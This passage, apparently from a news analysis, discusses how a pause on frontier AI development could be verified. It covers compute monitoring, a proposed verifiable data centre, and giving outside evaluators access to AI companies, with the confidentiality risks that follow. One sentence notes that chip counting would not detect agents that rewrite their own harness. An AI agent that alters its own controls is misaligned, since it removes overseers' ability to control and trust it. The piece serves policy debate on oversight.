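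The first rule is the easiest to check from a distance, because large training runs need a lot of power and chips. Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. They also want intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without the other country's cooperation. But counting chips would not detect agents that rewrite their own harness, and a data centre may look the same from outside whether its chips are serving customers or running experiments.

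The other rules depend on having people inside the company. Amodei wants the law to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. Anthropic suggests that evaluators monitor how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

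Inspectors who see enough to verify a pause will also see information that could help a competitor. Anthropic cited this risk as its reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment, although METR had seen the underlying evidence. Under an agreement between America and China, each side would have to trust inspectors with the same kind of information or develop hardware that can confirm compliance without revealing it.
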